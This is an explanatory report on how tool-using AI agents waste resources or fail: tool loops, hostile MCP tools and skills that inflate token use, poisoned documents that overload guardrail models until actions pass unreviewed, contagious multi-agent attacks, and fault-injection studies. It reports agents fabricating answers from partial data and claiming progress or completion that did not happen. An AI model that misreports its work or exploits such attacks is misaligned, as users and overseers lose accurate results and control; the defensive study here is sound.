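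Deletion can work much better if the host delays it. In *The Complexity Trap*, Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) tested a coding agent that hid tool results more than ten turns old but kept its own reasoning and actions. With Qwen3-Coder 480B, this cut the average cost per problem from $1.29 to $0.61, and the agent solved 54.8 per cent of problems instead of 53.4. Costs fell by at least half in four of the five model configurations. The success rate fell significantly in only one, from 40.4 to 36.4 per cent.

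The coding agent always had its ten most recent results, while Zhang and colleagues' agent had only the current one. A coding agent can also usually reopen a file. Delayed deletion is therefore reasonable for long tasks where the agent can look things up again, but it does little against a single oversized result. It would hide nothing in a ten-call session, and in a longer one the model could process a 125,000-token PDF ten times before the host hid it, at a cost of $10 without caching. To prevent that, the host has to shorten the PDF before the model first processes it.

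## Recognising tool loops and needlessly long tool procedures

A tool can make a session use a lot of resources without ever returning a large result, by repeatedly giving the agent a reason to make another call.

### How a run gets longer

In the invoice task, this could happen in several ordinary ways. The invoicing tool returns a notice that it has processed 20 of 400 records, so the agent calls it again. The tool rejects a call because of the date format, so the agent corrects the date and retries. Or the invoicing tool returns a note that the currency tool must first confirm the amounts, and the currency tool returns a note that the invoicing tool must first refresh them, so the agent alternates between the two.

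Each call is a reasonable response to the previous result. But neither the model nor any single tool server tracks the total, and the host does so only if its developer programmed it to.

Some of these runs never end on their own, while others finish but take far more steps than the task needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the length a task requires from the length a run reaches, and notes that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80.

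Even short responses become expensive this way. If progress notices and retries stretch the earlier ten-call session with small results to 60 calls, with responses averaging 500 tokens, its cost rises from $0.52 to $8.04 without caching and from $0.13 to $0.70 with perfect caching.

Developers also build such loops by accident. For *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a program to search the code of 6,549 agent projects on GitHub, then checked its 74 findings by hand. They confirmed 68 loops without an effective limit, in 47 projects. Seventeen were retries, 16 were repeated tool calls, and 14 were conversations between agents with no maximum number of turns. In a sample assistant from NVIDIA, whenever the model returned an empty answer, the program added a request for a real answer to the history and called the model again, with no limit on the number of repeats.

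Fewer than 1% of projects had a confirmed loop, but the true share is probably higher because the search could only find loops visible in the code. It would miss an agent that keeps making different calls without progressing.

A limit in one part of a program may not cover the whole loop. Suppose an agent can take at most ten turns, but a second program checks its answer and restarts it whenever the answer fails. Each run stays within the limit, but the restarts can go on forever. Hou and colleagues therefore counted a limit as effective only if it covered the entire repeated path.

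### Long procedures that end in a correct answer

Early attacks of this kind lengthened a single model response. *An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble on* (2024) describes prompts that made open-source models write roughly 2 to 13 times as much as usual. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) increased hidden reasoning by up to 46 times by planting unrelated problems in material the model read.

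A single response cannot exceed the model's output limit. In *Beyond Max Tokens* (January 2026), Zhou and colleagues avoided this limit by spreading the output over a series of tool calls. They tested six models on two collections of tool-use tasks, ToolBench and the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. The largest increase was on the Berkeley benchmark, where Mistral-Large wrote 57,255 output tokens per task, 658 times the 87 it wrote with a benign server.

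That ratio is so high mainly because Mistral-Large normally wrote only 87 tokens. Across the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, output ranged from 87 to 1,298 tokens normally and from 57,255 to 90,298 under attack. Mistral-Large's 57,255 was the smallest total under attack. The largest came from Seed-32B, whose output rose only 95-fold because it normally wrote 950 tokens. At $40 per million output tokens, the output would cost $2.29 for the Mistral-Large task and $3.61 for the Seed-32B task, despite the latter's much lower ratio.

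Depending on the model and benchmark, the agent went through the long procedure and still gave a correct answer in 76 to 96 per cent of attacked runs. With benign servers, it succeeded in 84 to 100 per cent. A user who looked only at the answers would usually have seen nothing wrong.

Zhou and colleagues tuned their server's text automatically, but the attack also worked with hand-written text, which led agents to produce between 32,853 and 71,032 output tokens per task. The hand-written version was less reliable, with agents both following the long procedure and answering correctly in 50 to 89 per cent of runs.

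The study's main weakness is that the agent was simulated. The tools returned fixed results, each task involved a single tool, and the agent had no other way to complete the task. A real agent might use a different tool, write a script or give up.

### Loops among several tools

In *Overthinking Loops in Agents*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026) added 14 hostile tools, spread over three MCP servers, to agents' larger set of normal tools. They left the normal tools, the user's question and the model unchanged. Some of the hostile tools required repeated confirmations, some sent the work back to an earlier stage, and some added side tasks. None did anything complicated. The extra resource use came from loops in which one tool's text led the agent to another tool, and eventually back to one it had already called.

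The researchers attribute these loops to the combination of tools in the registry, but the text also included instructions on what to call next. If neutral filler replaced that text, the loops would probably disappear. The attack is therefore partly prompt injection, and the results don't show that ordinary tools will form loops merely because an agent has many of them.

One of the study's two agents was Qwen-Code, a coding assistant that people use for real work. It had 44 normal tools. The researchers chose seven programming problems that every model could solve in a standard installation and ran each configuration five times. They counted input and output tokens together.

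| Model | Tokens with normal tools | Tokens with hostile tools added | Increase | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 31,600 | 343,900 | 10.9 times | 176 to 449 seconds |
| MiniMax-M2 | 45,900 | 6.5 million | 142.4 times | 82 to 2,260 seconds |
| Qwen3-Coder | 127,500 | 2.9 million | 22.4 times | 77 to 727 seconds |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 273,500 | 1.5 million | 5.5 times | 222 to 1,580 seconds |
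| GLM-4.6 | 334,300 | 33.8 million | 101.3 times | 89 to 925 seconds |

MiniMax-M2 had the largest increase, but GLM-4.6 used five times as many tokens. If nearly all of GLM-4.6's tokens were input, an average problem would cost about $270 without caching, at $8 per million tokens, or about $14 if nearly all of them came from the cache, at $0.40 per million.

These averages also depend on where the experiment cut runs off. Sessions could last up to 1,000 turns, and some combinations of model and problem never finished. GLM-4.6 used 971 times its normal number of tokens on one problem, and MiniMax-M2 used 610 times its normal number on another. Both used up their computing budgets without producing an answer. Stricter limits would have lowered the averages, and looser ones would probably have raised them.

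The other agent simply alternated between reasoning and tool calls. It had 100 randomly chosen normal tools for each question, and its token use rose by at most 14.6 times. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, five of the six models used between 2.5 and 10.8 times as many tokens but kept roughly nine-tenths or more of their accuracy. The sixth, DeepSeek-V3.2, fell from 70 to 27 per cent. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, three models that had solved between 30 and 41 per cent of the tasks then solved fewer than 10 per cent.

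The HumanEval results deserve some caution because the models solved only 20 to 77 per cent of the tasks even when all the tools were normal. Models of this class usually solve nearly all of them. Something in the set-up, perhaps the 100 mostly irrelevant tools, was already lowering their scores.

Adding normal tools did not weaken the attack. On HumanEval, GLM-4.7 used 7.6 times its normal tokens with only the hostile tools and 14.6 times with both kinds. Making the model more concise did not reliably help either. Lee and colleagues tried NoWait, which prevents a model from generating words such as "wait" and "alternatively" that tend to prolong its reasoning, but token use still rose by up to 15.4 times. NoWait shortens individual steps but does not stop a loop from adding more.

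On very hard programming problems, the coding agent's models sometimes entered long loops even with only normal tools, so the researchers restricted the experiment to problems that every model could solve. An operator whose agent handles difficult work should therefore expect occasional loops even if every tool is trustworthy.

### Clawdrain and the effect of a full set of tools

In *Clawdrain*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested a malicious skill in a full installation of OpenClaw, with real bills from the model providers. The skill puts the agent through a multi-stage verification procedure that demands corrections, then returns the legitimate result. The current version of the paper, from November 2026, covers Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Median cumulative input was 2.7 to 16.4 times that of normal runs.

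The three models behaved differently. One pattern was to follow the procedure literally and write out everything it demanded. Another was to write a script for the repetitive part, which reduced the work. The third was to spend a lot of reasoning on trial and error. The resources a hostile procedure will use are therefore hard to predict from the procedure alone, and an operator who changes models should measure them again.

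The first version of the paper, from March, used only Gemini 2.5 Pro and reported increases of about 6 to 7 times in successful runs, where the task was to fetch the latest BBC headline. In one of those runs, the agent twice made mistakes in the text that the skill required, then wrote a one-line script to produce it. After that, each call needed a short command instead of a long generated passage.

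The run that used the most tokens in that version did not return a correct result. The agent could not satisfy the skill's checks, decided that the verification system was faulty and abandoned the skill. It then tried the normal skill, searched the web for other sources, stopped stuck processes and retried the original service. The run took more than 11 minutes and used about 249,000 tokens. Among successful runs, the highest token use was about 190,000, in a run that took less than two minutes.

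This is only one failed run, but it shows a problem with judging attacks by their success rate. Treating failed attacks as harmless would have meant overlooking the session that used the most tokens. Operators should record token use for every run, including runs where the agent recognised that something was wrong. Access to other tools helped the agent in one run and gave it more ways to use up tokens in the other.

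The first version also mentions reports from OpenClaw users whose badly configured automations consumed 5.7 million tokens overnight without any attack. At $8 per million input tokens, this would cost up to about $46 if most of the tokens were input.

### Why 658 and 16 are not comparable

The figures of 658 and 16.4 measure different things, so they don't show that one attack is about 40 times as bad as the other. Zhou and colleagues counted the tokens the model wrote, while Dong and colleagues counted the tokens it processed as input over the whole session.

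The reported increase in token use can differ several-fold for the same run, depending on which tokens are counted. In the first version's most expensive successful run, output rose from about 425 tokens to 14,000, a factor of 33, while total context rose from about 28,000 to 190,000, a factor of less than 7.

The baselines also differ greatly. Mistral-Large normally needed 87 output tokens for a task in the simulated agent, while OpenClaw used about 28,000 tokens of context to fetch one headline. An attack that added 57,000 tokens to that OpenClaw session once would only triple the total, though resending those tokens in later requests would increase it further.

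The environment also matters, because the simulated agent could not write a script to shorten the work, as OpenClaw did, but it also could not start a resource-intensive search for alternatives. Dong and colleagues also used milder settings than Zhou and colleagues in the runs that succeeded. No simple conversion between the two results would account for these differences. The 142-fold increase in Qwen-Code isn't directly comparable with either result, since it combines input and output.

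Ratios are still useful for comparing two runs of the same task on the same agent, as long as both count the same tokens.

### Signs in a trace

A trace is the host's record of a run, including each tool call, its arguments and its result. The clearest sign of a loop in a trace is a call that repeats an earlier one with the same arguments and gets the same result, because the repeated call adds no information. *DeLoop* (2026) defines a loop this way. In its example, an agent counting clusters of servers ran the same search three times. It had not marked the server it found as visited, so the search kept returning the same coordinates.

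This definition does not count a repeated call as a loop if the call returns a new result. This is useful for slow jobs, where a change from 40 to 60 per cent complete shows progress.

Hosts can check for repeated calls automatically. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent whose host compares each call's tool name and arguments with those of the 20 most recent calls, and catches stuck loops within three repetitions. Its developers added the check because the agent kept trying to read files that did not exist, and step limits were too coarse to catch this. But a check that ignores results could also stop an agent that is legitimately polling a running job, so for tools that report progress, the host should compare results too.

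Exact matching misses many resource-intensive runs. An agent repairing a malformed record changes its arguments slightly each time, and successive progress notices contain different numbers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends also checking whether recent actions are nearly identical and whether a task-specific measure of progress has stopped changing. For the invoice agent, that measure could be the number of invoices it has matched to payments.

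| Sign | Possible innocent cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Same call, arguments and result | The agent did not record a finished step | Whether anything changed between the calls |
| Similar calls with small changes | Repair of a malformed record | Whether the error also changes |
| Return to an earlier tool because another tool's text points there | One tool needs fresh data from the other | Whether the earlier tool returns anything new |
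| Calls that continue after the requested output exists | A final check | Whether the user asked for the check, and whether it can finish |
| Several new tools soon after one tool fails | A reasonable search for an alternative | How much the agent spends after the failure |
| Many steps with few new facts or changes | A difficult search | How many steps a direct solution would need |

Calls that continue after the task is complete can be easy to miss because every response may be true. *OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) found that a truthful "still pending" status kept agents checking, which increased calls by an average of about 4 to 19 times, depending on the model. The models tested included Claude Sonnet 5.

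The last sign in the table requires some judgement. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* gives an example of a run with 98 agent actions over 22 minutes that changed outside systems only twice, by renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person. Two changes would be suspicious if the task was to update 50 records, but normal if the task was research. For tasks that only read data, counting new facts makes more sense.

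An agent's own account of its progress is weak evidence. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, had an agent make repeated changes to improve a measurable outcome. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but in 56 per cent of them the outcome stayed the same or got worse. This was a small pilot with one agent, so the percentage may not apply elsewhere. Even so, the host should check progress independently before letting an agent continue, for example by counting the records in a database or running a test, because the agent's claim alone is no real check.

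Looking beyond consecutive calls also helps. Lee and colleagues suspect that normal tool calls mixed with hostile ones made the repetition less regular and harder to recognise. A reviewer can list the tools in the order the agent called them, mark every return to an earlier tool, and read the result just before each return. If several of those results contain instructions on what to call next, the tools may be prolonging the run.

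If one tool looks responsible, the operator can run the same task with and without it, using test data and a firm spending limit. This is essentially how Lee and colleagues measured the effect of their hostile tools. Bai and colleagues found that token use can easily differ twofold between ordinary runs of the same task, so one run of each kind is not enough. Five runs of each kind would make a tenfold increase obvious, but a 20 per cent increase could still be due to chance.

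## Checking guardrails, other agents and shared hardware for overload

An agent stuck in a loop can slow down or stop agents working on unrelated tasks if they share a resource with it, such as a GPU server, an account with a model provider, a disk or a safety checker.

### Shared GPU servers

Zhou and colleagues measured this effect in *Beyond Max Tokens*, along with the increases in output described earlier. They ran 25 sessions at a time alongside a fixed, harmless workload on one machine with eight Nvidia H200 GPUs. Peak use of the key-value cache was typically under 1 per cent without the attack and 35 to 74 per cent with it. Energy use rose by 100 to 560 times. The harmless workload lost about half its speed on average, with losses of 35 to 66 per cent depending on the model and benchmark.

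The workload slowed down even though the cache was never more than about three-quarters full, so an alarm set at 90 per cent would not have gone off. An operator should also track how many tokens per second ordinary requests receive. Even in the case with the largest increase in energy use, from 5.6 watt-hours to 3.2 kilowatt-hours, the energy would cost only about 50 cents at $0.15 per kilowatt-hour.

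Token counts predict the memory figures fairly well. With Llama-3.3-70B, attacked sessions on the Berkeley benchmark wrote about 77,000 tokens each. At 330 kilobytes per token, 25 sessions need about 640 gigabytes. The eight GPUs have roughly 1,130 gigabytes, of which the model takes up 140, so the sessions would fill about 64 per cent of the rest, close to the measured peak of 66 per cent. The match is partly luck, because the sessions did not all peak together and their input also takes up space. By the same calculation, a server with four 80-gigabyte GPUs would have room for only about seven such sessions.

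*Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (2026) found that when the cache does fill up, all users on the server face similar delays. When the cache is nearly full, the server can also waste computation by repeatedly interrupting requests and resuming them later.

The H200 results come from a simulated agent, and the harmless workload shared the machine with up to 25 attacked sessions. One attacked session among 24 normal ones would do much less damage. The length of the attacked sessions also matters. OverThink, which lengthens a single response, slowed the harmless workload by at most about 20 per cent.

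Smaller or less efficient servers can fail completely. *ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used prompts that made models write extremely long answers. On a private server with 16 Ascend processors, a few such requests a minute cut throughput to as little as 1 per cent of normal, and in extreme cases the service stopped. The attacker sends prompts directly, but a tool response that leads to equally long output would put the same load on the server. Zhang and colleagues point out that the throughput result comes from a controlled, self-hosted system. It does not show that the attack would work against a large commercial provider.

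Li and colleagues concluded that limiting output length helps little. On a server with four RTX 2080 Ti cards, consumer hardware from 2018, limiting answers to 256 tokens still left the service slow, and only a limit of 128 kept it stable. The weak hardware probably explains much of this. With the 256-token limit, the attack generated at most about 43 tokens per second in total, while the harmless workload on the H200 machine normally ran at 2,900 to 5,100. A reasonable output limit should help considerably more on a modern server.

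Changing the order of work was more effective. The tested scheduler let each request generate a fixed number of tokens, then moved it to the back of the queue. The service stayed up, but legitimate long answers took longer, and several attackers at once could still congest the queue.

### Shared quotas

*Autonomy Comes with Costs*, by Luo, Dai and colleagues, argues that attacks on a rented model's computing resources are unlikely to affect other users' agents much, because large providers isolate their customers from one another. That is probably right about hardware, but agents on the same account often share a rate limit.

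Suppose an account allows a million input tokens per minute. Two sessions like the earlier ten-call example with large results would use 940,000 of them if they ran within the same minute and the provider counted cached input. That would leave only 60,000 for the company's other agents, which would start receiving errors even though the provider's service was working normally. An agent that handles urgent work should therefore have its own allowance.

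### Files and memory that agents never release

AgentDoS, a tool by Luo and colleagues, tests resource use in the agent software itself. It searches an agent's source code for operations that store data and works out when the agent releases that data. A language model then writes requests intended to trigger those operations, and the tool monitors memory and disk use until the agent stops responding or the test ends.

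The researchers tested 20 popular open-source agents and found 36 vulnerabilities in 16 of them, including AutoGPT, Dify and LangFlow. They confirmed all 36 by hand. The code search had flagged 2,025 operations as potential problems, and the researchers grouped these by when the agent releases the data.

| When the agent releases the data | Share of flagged operations | Example of a fault | Limit to set |
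|---|---|---|---|
| After one exchange with the user | 77.3% | The agent loads the same large page into memory many times | Total memory per request |
| At the end of the chat session | 14.1% | A history buffer grows with every exchange | Total memory per session |
| Never | 8.6% | Downloaded files stay on the disk | Total disk space, with automatic deletion |

In the history-buffer case, the agent stored old messages without sending them to the model, so the context window did not limit their size and the problem would not have appeared in the token bill. In another agent, each download had a 30-second timeout, which limited a single file to roughly 300 megabytes. But the agent never deleted the files, so disk use could keep growing across sessions.

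AutoGPT's developers fixed a similar fault by limiting each download to 100 megabytes and each task's folder to 1 gigabyte, and by deleting the folder when the task ends. Luo and colleagues consider such fixes effective, but the limits can also block legitimate work. For example, a literature review that needs more than a gigabyte of papers would fail in AutoGPT.

Checking public vulnerability databases will miss many of these faults. Only 15 of the 36 vulnerabilities had received identifiers in the CVE catalogue, the standard public list, and all 15 were in AutoGPT, SuperAGI and AgentScope. An operator who looked up Dify or LangFlow would have found none of the five vulnerabilities that the researchers discovered in those two projects. Testing an agent with AgentDoS takes about six hours and costs about $44 on average, but the tool needs the agent's source code, and AgentDoS's developers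 share the tool only with approved researchers.

The test machines were deliberately small, with 4 GB of memory and 10 GB of disk space unless an agent specified its own minimum. A larger disk would take longer to fill, but it would still fill eventually if nobody deleted the files. The request that fails may come from a user who did nothing unusual, so the host should record storage use by session as well as check who was active during the crash.

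AgentDoS tested only for exhausted memory and disk space. Operators should check processes and network connections in the same way, since a cancelled task can leave both open.

### Overloading the safety checker

A guardrail checks each action an agent proposes before the agent takes it. Many operators use a second language model as the guardrail. This model reads the agent's recent history and the proposed action, often writes an analysis, and then allows or blocks the action. The agent has to wait for this decision, so anything that slows down the guardrail also slows down the agent.

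In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted text in material that an agent would fetch, which made the guardrail's analyses 13 to 63 times their normal length across eight guardrail models. A common filter for prompt injection gave the planted text less than a 0.1 per cent probability of being an attack. Some of the models, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, were old by the time of the study, so current models may respond differently.

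The researchers tested the effect on other agents by having four worker agents share one guardrail that handled requests one at a time. One worker read a poisoned document and occupied the guardrail for more than 12 minutes. The others waited 113 to 146 seconds, and throughput fell by 23.3 per cent. The slowest check in these multi-agent tests took 731 seconds, 148 times as long as normal. The average slowdown was much smaller, at 1.6 to 10.3 times, depending on how the text reached the guardrail.

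In the worst cases, the guardrail wrote about 82,000 tokens before it hit its output limit, compared with about 700 in a normal check. A 5,000-token limit would have ended the slowest check after roughly 45 seconds. Operators should therefore base the limit on the length of normal checks rather than on the model's maximum output.

A guardrail that gives short answers may be safer still. ShieldAgent, which checks agents that operate a desktop computer, uses a model trained to write only about 170 tokens per check. Planted text alone did not overcome this training, so the researchers had to force the model to continue past its normal stopping point, which raised the time per action from 12 to 179 seconds. An attacker who controls only a document could not normally do this. But a guardrail with less room for analysis may misjudge complicated cases.

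Switching to a more capable model is not a dependable fix. Zhou, Wang and colleagues argue that more capable models make the problem worse because they follow the planted text more faithfully, but their results are mixed. In a test with web pages, the same text made GPT-4o-mini 27.6 times slower and DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, 6.9 times slower.

### When the checker does not answer in time

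If a guardrail times out, the host can allow the action (fail open) or block it (fail closed). Zhou, Wang and colleagues compared the two using an agent that attempted ten shopping tasks on a test website.

| Condition | Tasks completed | Guardrail time per step | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5 of 10 | 1.3 seconds | 0 |
| Attack, no 30-second limit | 4 of 10 | 35.3 seconds | 5 |
| Attack, allow after 30 seconds | 6 of 10 | 22.3 seconds | 17 |
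| Attack, block after 30 seconds | 3 of 10 | 57.5 seconds | 34 |

Ten tasks are too few to tell whether the completion rate really changed. The results for individual actions are more informative. When the host failed open, the agent completed a checkout in which 10 of the 11 checks timed out, and submitted the payment without a review. When the host failed closed, it blocked 34 of 55 actions.

In the last row of the table, the average step took 57.5 seconds even though each check should have ended after 30. The host may have repeated checks or kept waiting after the timeout. An operator should measure how long the host takes to block an action rather than rely on the timeout setting.

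The researchers conclude that the attacker wins whichever policy the operator chooses. This is too pessimistic if the host can apply different policies to different actions. It could block payments, deletions and outgoing messages that have no verdict, but let the agent read an approved internal document. Opening an arbitrary web address is risky because it can leak private data through the address itself. For urgent actions, the host could ask a person or apply a fixed rule, such as allowing payments below a certain amount to known suppliers.

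A guardrail that fails closed still interrupts the affected task, but giving each agent its own share of the guardrail's time can keep the interruption from spreading to other agents.

Some systems fail open although nobody chose that policy. In one of the multi-agent tests, the guardrail used up its output limit and then passed malicious content it would normally block. ShieldAgent's software, by contrast, treated a missing verdict as unsafe. An operator can test how a host fails by replacing the guardrail with a test version that returns nothing, or half an answer, and checking whether a harmless test action goes ahead.

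### Messages between agents

Agents that work together can pass an overload on to one another. CORBA, an attack published in Findings of ACL 2026, makes an agent keep doing pointless work and spread the attack to other agents through its messages. In tests on AutoGen and Camel, two frameworks for building groups of agents, it spread through groups with different patterns of connections.

A separate budget for each agent does not prevent this, because every newly affected agent has its own budget to use up. Ten agents with a $1 limit each can spend $10 on a task that should have cost a few cents. The host should also set one budget for the whole task and count against it everything the agents do for each other.

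Even without a contagious message, one document can create work in several places. In one guardrail test, an agent passed a poisoned document to three specialist agents, which triggered three separate checks. When agents worked one after another, the delays added up.

*Agents of Chaos*, a collection of eleven case studies, describes uncontrolled resource use, denial of service and the spread of unsafe practices between agents in realistic deployments. In several cases, agents reported that they had completed a task when the system's state showed they had not. This is another reason to check agents' progress independently.

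### Questions to ask about each shared component

An operator can measure most of these effects with a version of the H200 experiment. The operator runs a fixed, harmless workload on a test copy of the system and records its speed, then runs it again next to an agent whose test tool returns very large or slow responses, and compares the two speeds. The table lists other questions to ask.

| Shared component | Questions | Answer that should cause concern |
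|---|---|---|
| GPU server | How many sessions of the maximum length fit in memory? How fast do ordinary requests run beside them? | The host allows more sessions than would fit |
| Provider account | Which agents share the rate limit? Can one of them use all of it? | An experimental agent shares a limit with an urgent one |
| Disk and memory | What deletes each file or buffer, and when? Is there a limit on the total? | Only individual files have a limit |
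| Processes and connections | Does cancelling a task close everything it opened? | Their number keeps rising after tasks end |
| Tool server | Can one agent's calls delay calls from the others? | All calls wait in a single queue |
| Guardrail | How long is a normal check? Does each agent have its own share of time? What happens to each type of action without a verdict? | The host allows a payment when the guardrail returns nothing |
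| Other agents | Can one message start work in several agents? Does one budget cover all of it? | Each agent has a budget, but the task does not |

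## Testing how agents handle partial, malformed and outdated data

A faulty tool can also harm an agent's user without using extra resources. If the invoicing tool returns only half of its list, the agent may add up the amounts it received and quickly report a total that is far too low. No limit on tokens, time or storage would catch this. To find out whether an agent makes such mistakes, the operator has to make a tool fail on purpose and compare the agent's answer with the right one, a method known as fault injection.

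A run counts as a fabrication if it ends with a wrong or unsupported answer stated as fact, and as an honest failure if the agent reports that it could not get the result or gives no result. Honest failures do much less harm because the user knows to look elsewhere.

### How to run a fault-injection test

To test the invoice agent, a tester could fill a test database with invoices whose overdue total they know, then run the task several times with every tool working. Next, they would make the invoicing tool return only half the rows on the agent's first call, change nothing else, and run the task several more times. They would then grade each final answer as correct, a fabrication or an honest failure.

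Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford used this method on a larger scale in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026). Their test system, RetryRealistic, has 30 multi-step tasks involving real files, databases, a local web server and a restricted command line. Each task has a known correct answer, a call chosen in advance to fail, and a second route to the answer, so an agent that notices the fault can still succeed. If an operator's own task has no second route, the best an agent can do is report that it failed, and that should count as a pass.

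One fault-free run is not enough for a baseline. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) found that two fault-free runs of the same task with the same model ended in the same state only 63.3 per cent of the time. Compared with a single fault-free run, three of the four faults in that study would have looked harmful, although their effect on the end state was within ordinary variation.

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) removes the variation that comes from the tools by recording every tool response during a clean run, then replaying the responses with one of them changed. A developer can add a fix and rerun the agent against the same fault. But the model's behaviour can still vary. Llama-3.3-70B passed 1 of 10 scenarios with irrelevant tool results in the main comparison and 3 of 10 in the baseline for another experiment, so a gain of one or two scenarios after a fix may not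 be due to the fix.

The tester should also confirm that the fault reached the agent, because runs where it did not can make the agent look more robust than it is. In 118 of RetryRealistic's 2,100 faulted runs, the agent never made the call that was supposed to fail. The partial-data fault was applied in 307 runs, but in 84 of them it left the data unchanged, for example because the query returned only one row.

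Grading works best when outputs are compared with the known answer. Kaynar and colleagues used two models to classify what had gone wrong in each run, and the two classifications matched in 67 per cent of a sample of 216 runs. Agreement rose to 94 per cent when the only labels were correct, fabrication and honest failure.

### What four agents did with nine faults

Kaynar and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Depending on the model, 19 to 68 per cent of faulted runs ended in a correct answer and 6 to 26 per cent in a fabrication. DeepSeek-V4 did best on both measures. Claude Haiku was correct nearly as often, in 63 per cent of runs, but fabricated more than three times as often, so comparing only their success rates would miss most of the difference between them.

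The type of fault mattered even more than the model.

| Fault | Correct | Fabrication | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| File or record not found | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

The other four faults, which included timeouts and locked databases, led to fabrication in 6 to 15 per cent of runs.

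In one run with partial data, a truncated read returned half the rows of a revenue table. The agent added them up and reported that total revenue across all rows was $32,000, about a third less than the true total of $48,750. Its arithmetic was right and its figures came from the database, but it wrongly assumed that it had all the rows.

The 38.3 per cent figure probably understates how often degraded data leads to fabrication. It counts 124 fabrications in 324 runs, but only 223 of those runs actually received degraded data. If all the fabrications occurred in those 223 runs, the rate among them was about 56 per cent. However, the published rates cover only faulted runs, and a small model like Llama-3.1-8B probably gets some of these tasks wrong even when the tools work, so the faults may not account for all of the errors.

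A second experiment by Kaynar and colleagues gives a better estimate of the effect of partial data, because it made the same call fail in 27 tasks and varied only what the call returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2 per cent of runs when the call returned partial data, 19.8 per cent when it returned a valid but empty result, and 16.0 per cent when it returned an explicit denial. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in a quarter of its runs with partial data and in none with a denial.

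Agents gave so few correct answers when denied permission partly because the test prevented them from changing file permissions. Without this restriction, DeepSeek-V4's success rate on that fault rose from 9.7 to 81.9 per cent. Few operators would want an agent to override a permission on its own, so admitting failure is arguably the right result.

These faults were ordinary, as were the data faults in the other studies discussed here. They show what an attacker who controls a tool could exploit, but not how often an attack would succeed, which would also depend on the attacker's access and the operator's checks.

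### Why agents that retried often fabricated less

Some of the faults persisted however often the agent repeated the call. In runs with these faults, agents fabricated 20.7 per cent of the time when they retried a visibly failing call at most once, and 7.0 per cent when they retried it three or more times. Of the runs with three or more retries, 82.2 per cent ended in honest failure.

Agents mainly retry when they see an error message. A truncated result looks like a success, so the agent has no obvious reason to retry and bases its answer on that result. Kaynar and colleagues call this silent ingestion. The runs with few retries therefore include those where the agent never noticed a problem. In 554 of the 609 runs where a partial-data or malformed-output fault took effect, the agent repeated the affected call at most once, and 27.8 per cent of those 554 runs ended in fabrication.

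Forcing agents to retry more would probably not reduce fabrication. When the fault was a denial, fabrication stayed between 11 and 15 per cent however often the agent retried. Agents that retried three or more times reached the correct answer in only 10.9 per cent of runs, because the same call kept failing. It is unclear whether repeating a truncated query helps, since agents did so more than once in only 55 runs.

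Written reasoning gives the agent a chance to notice that a result looks incomplete. When the researchers removed it, the fabrication rate rose from 17.3 to 25.6 per cent overall and from 38 to 52 per cent when the data was partial, while the share of correct answers stayed the same.

This doesn't mean that a reasoning model is always safer, so operators should test the model they intend to use. Kraishan compared three reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families and found that the reasoning models were 9.3 percentage points less likely to treat a faulty result as a problem. Both findings can be true, because removing the reasoning from one model is a different test from comparing two models with different training. Kraishan also counted a problem as noticed only if the agent's text showed it, so the reasoning models may have noticed some problems without mentioning them.

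### A monitor that checks answers against tool outputs

Kaynar and colleagues also built a monitor to catch fabrications. After an error appears, a second, stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reviews each of the agent's steps and can send the agent advice. When the agent submits an answer, ordinary code checks whether its main values appear in any tool output. If the answer is a sum, average or count, the code recalculates it from the rows the agent retrieved. If the answer contains no value to check, the monitor prompts the agent to restate it. In the remaining cases, the stronger model checks whether the agent has drifted into answering a different question. If the monitor flags a problem, the agent can revise its answer once.

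The researchers used code because an earlier version, which asked a model whether the answer was fabricated, worked badly. Of the model's 118 flags, 46 were on wrong answers and 39 on correct ones.

| Version of the agent | Correct | Fabrication, all faults | Fabrication, partial data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 45.6% | 17.3% | 38.3% |
| Without written reasoning | 45.5% | 25.6% | 52% |
| With an instruction not to fabricate | 44.9% | 13.7% | 40% |
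| With the monitor, but no drift check | 54.7% | 13.4% | 40.7% |
| With the full monitor | 56.3% | 10.8% | 32.1% |

The full monitor reduced fabrication for all four models. The share of correct answers rose most for the two Llama models, by about 20 percentage points each, so some of the improvement may have come from a stronger model's advice rather than from the checks. For Claude Haiku, fabrication fell by 6.9 percentage points, but correct answers fell by 5.7. The code sometimes calculated the wrong quantity and rejected correct answers, for example when a task asked for a total converted to another unit.

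The monitor made an average of 6.4 extra model calls per run, while the agent took 11 steps. Nearly all of these calls reviewed individual steps, since the final check needs at most one. Each review includes the growing record of the run, and anyone who can cause errors can also trigger reviews. The task's budget should therefore cover the reviews too.

The monitor helped least with partial data. In 224 of the 324 runs with that fault, no error appeared, so the monitor never acted. The final check could not have helped much either, because it can confirm that an answer matches the tool outputs but not that the outputs are complete. In the revenue example, the code would add up the rows the agent received and get $32,000 again.

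### Faults with and without an error message

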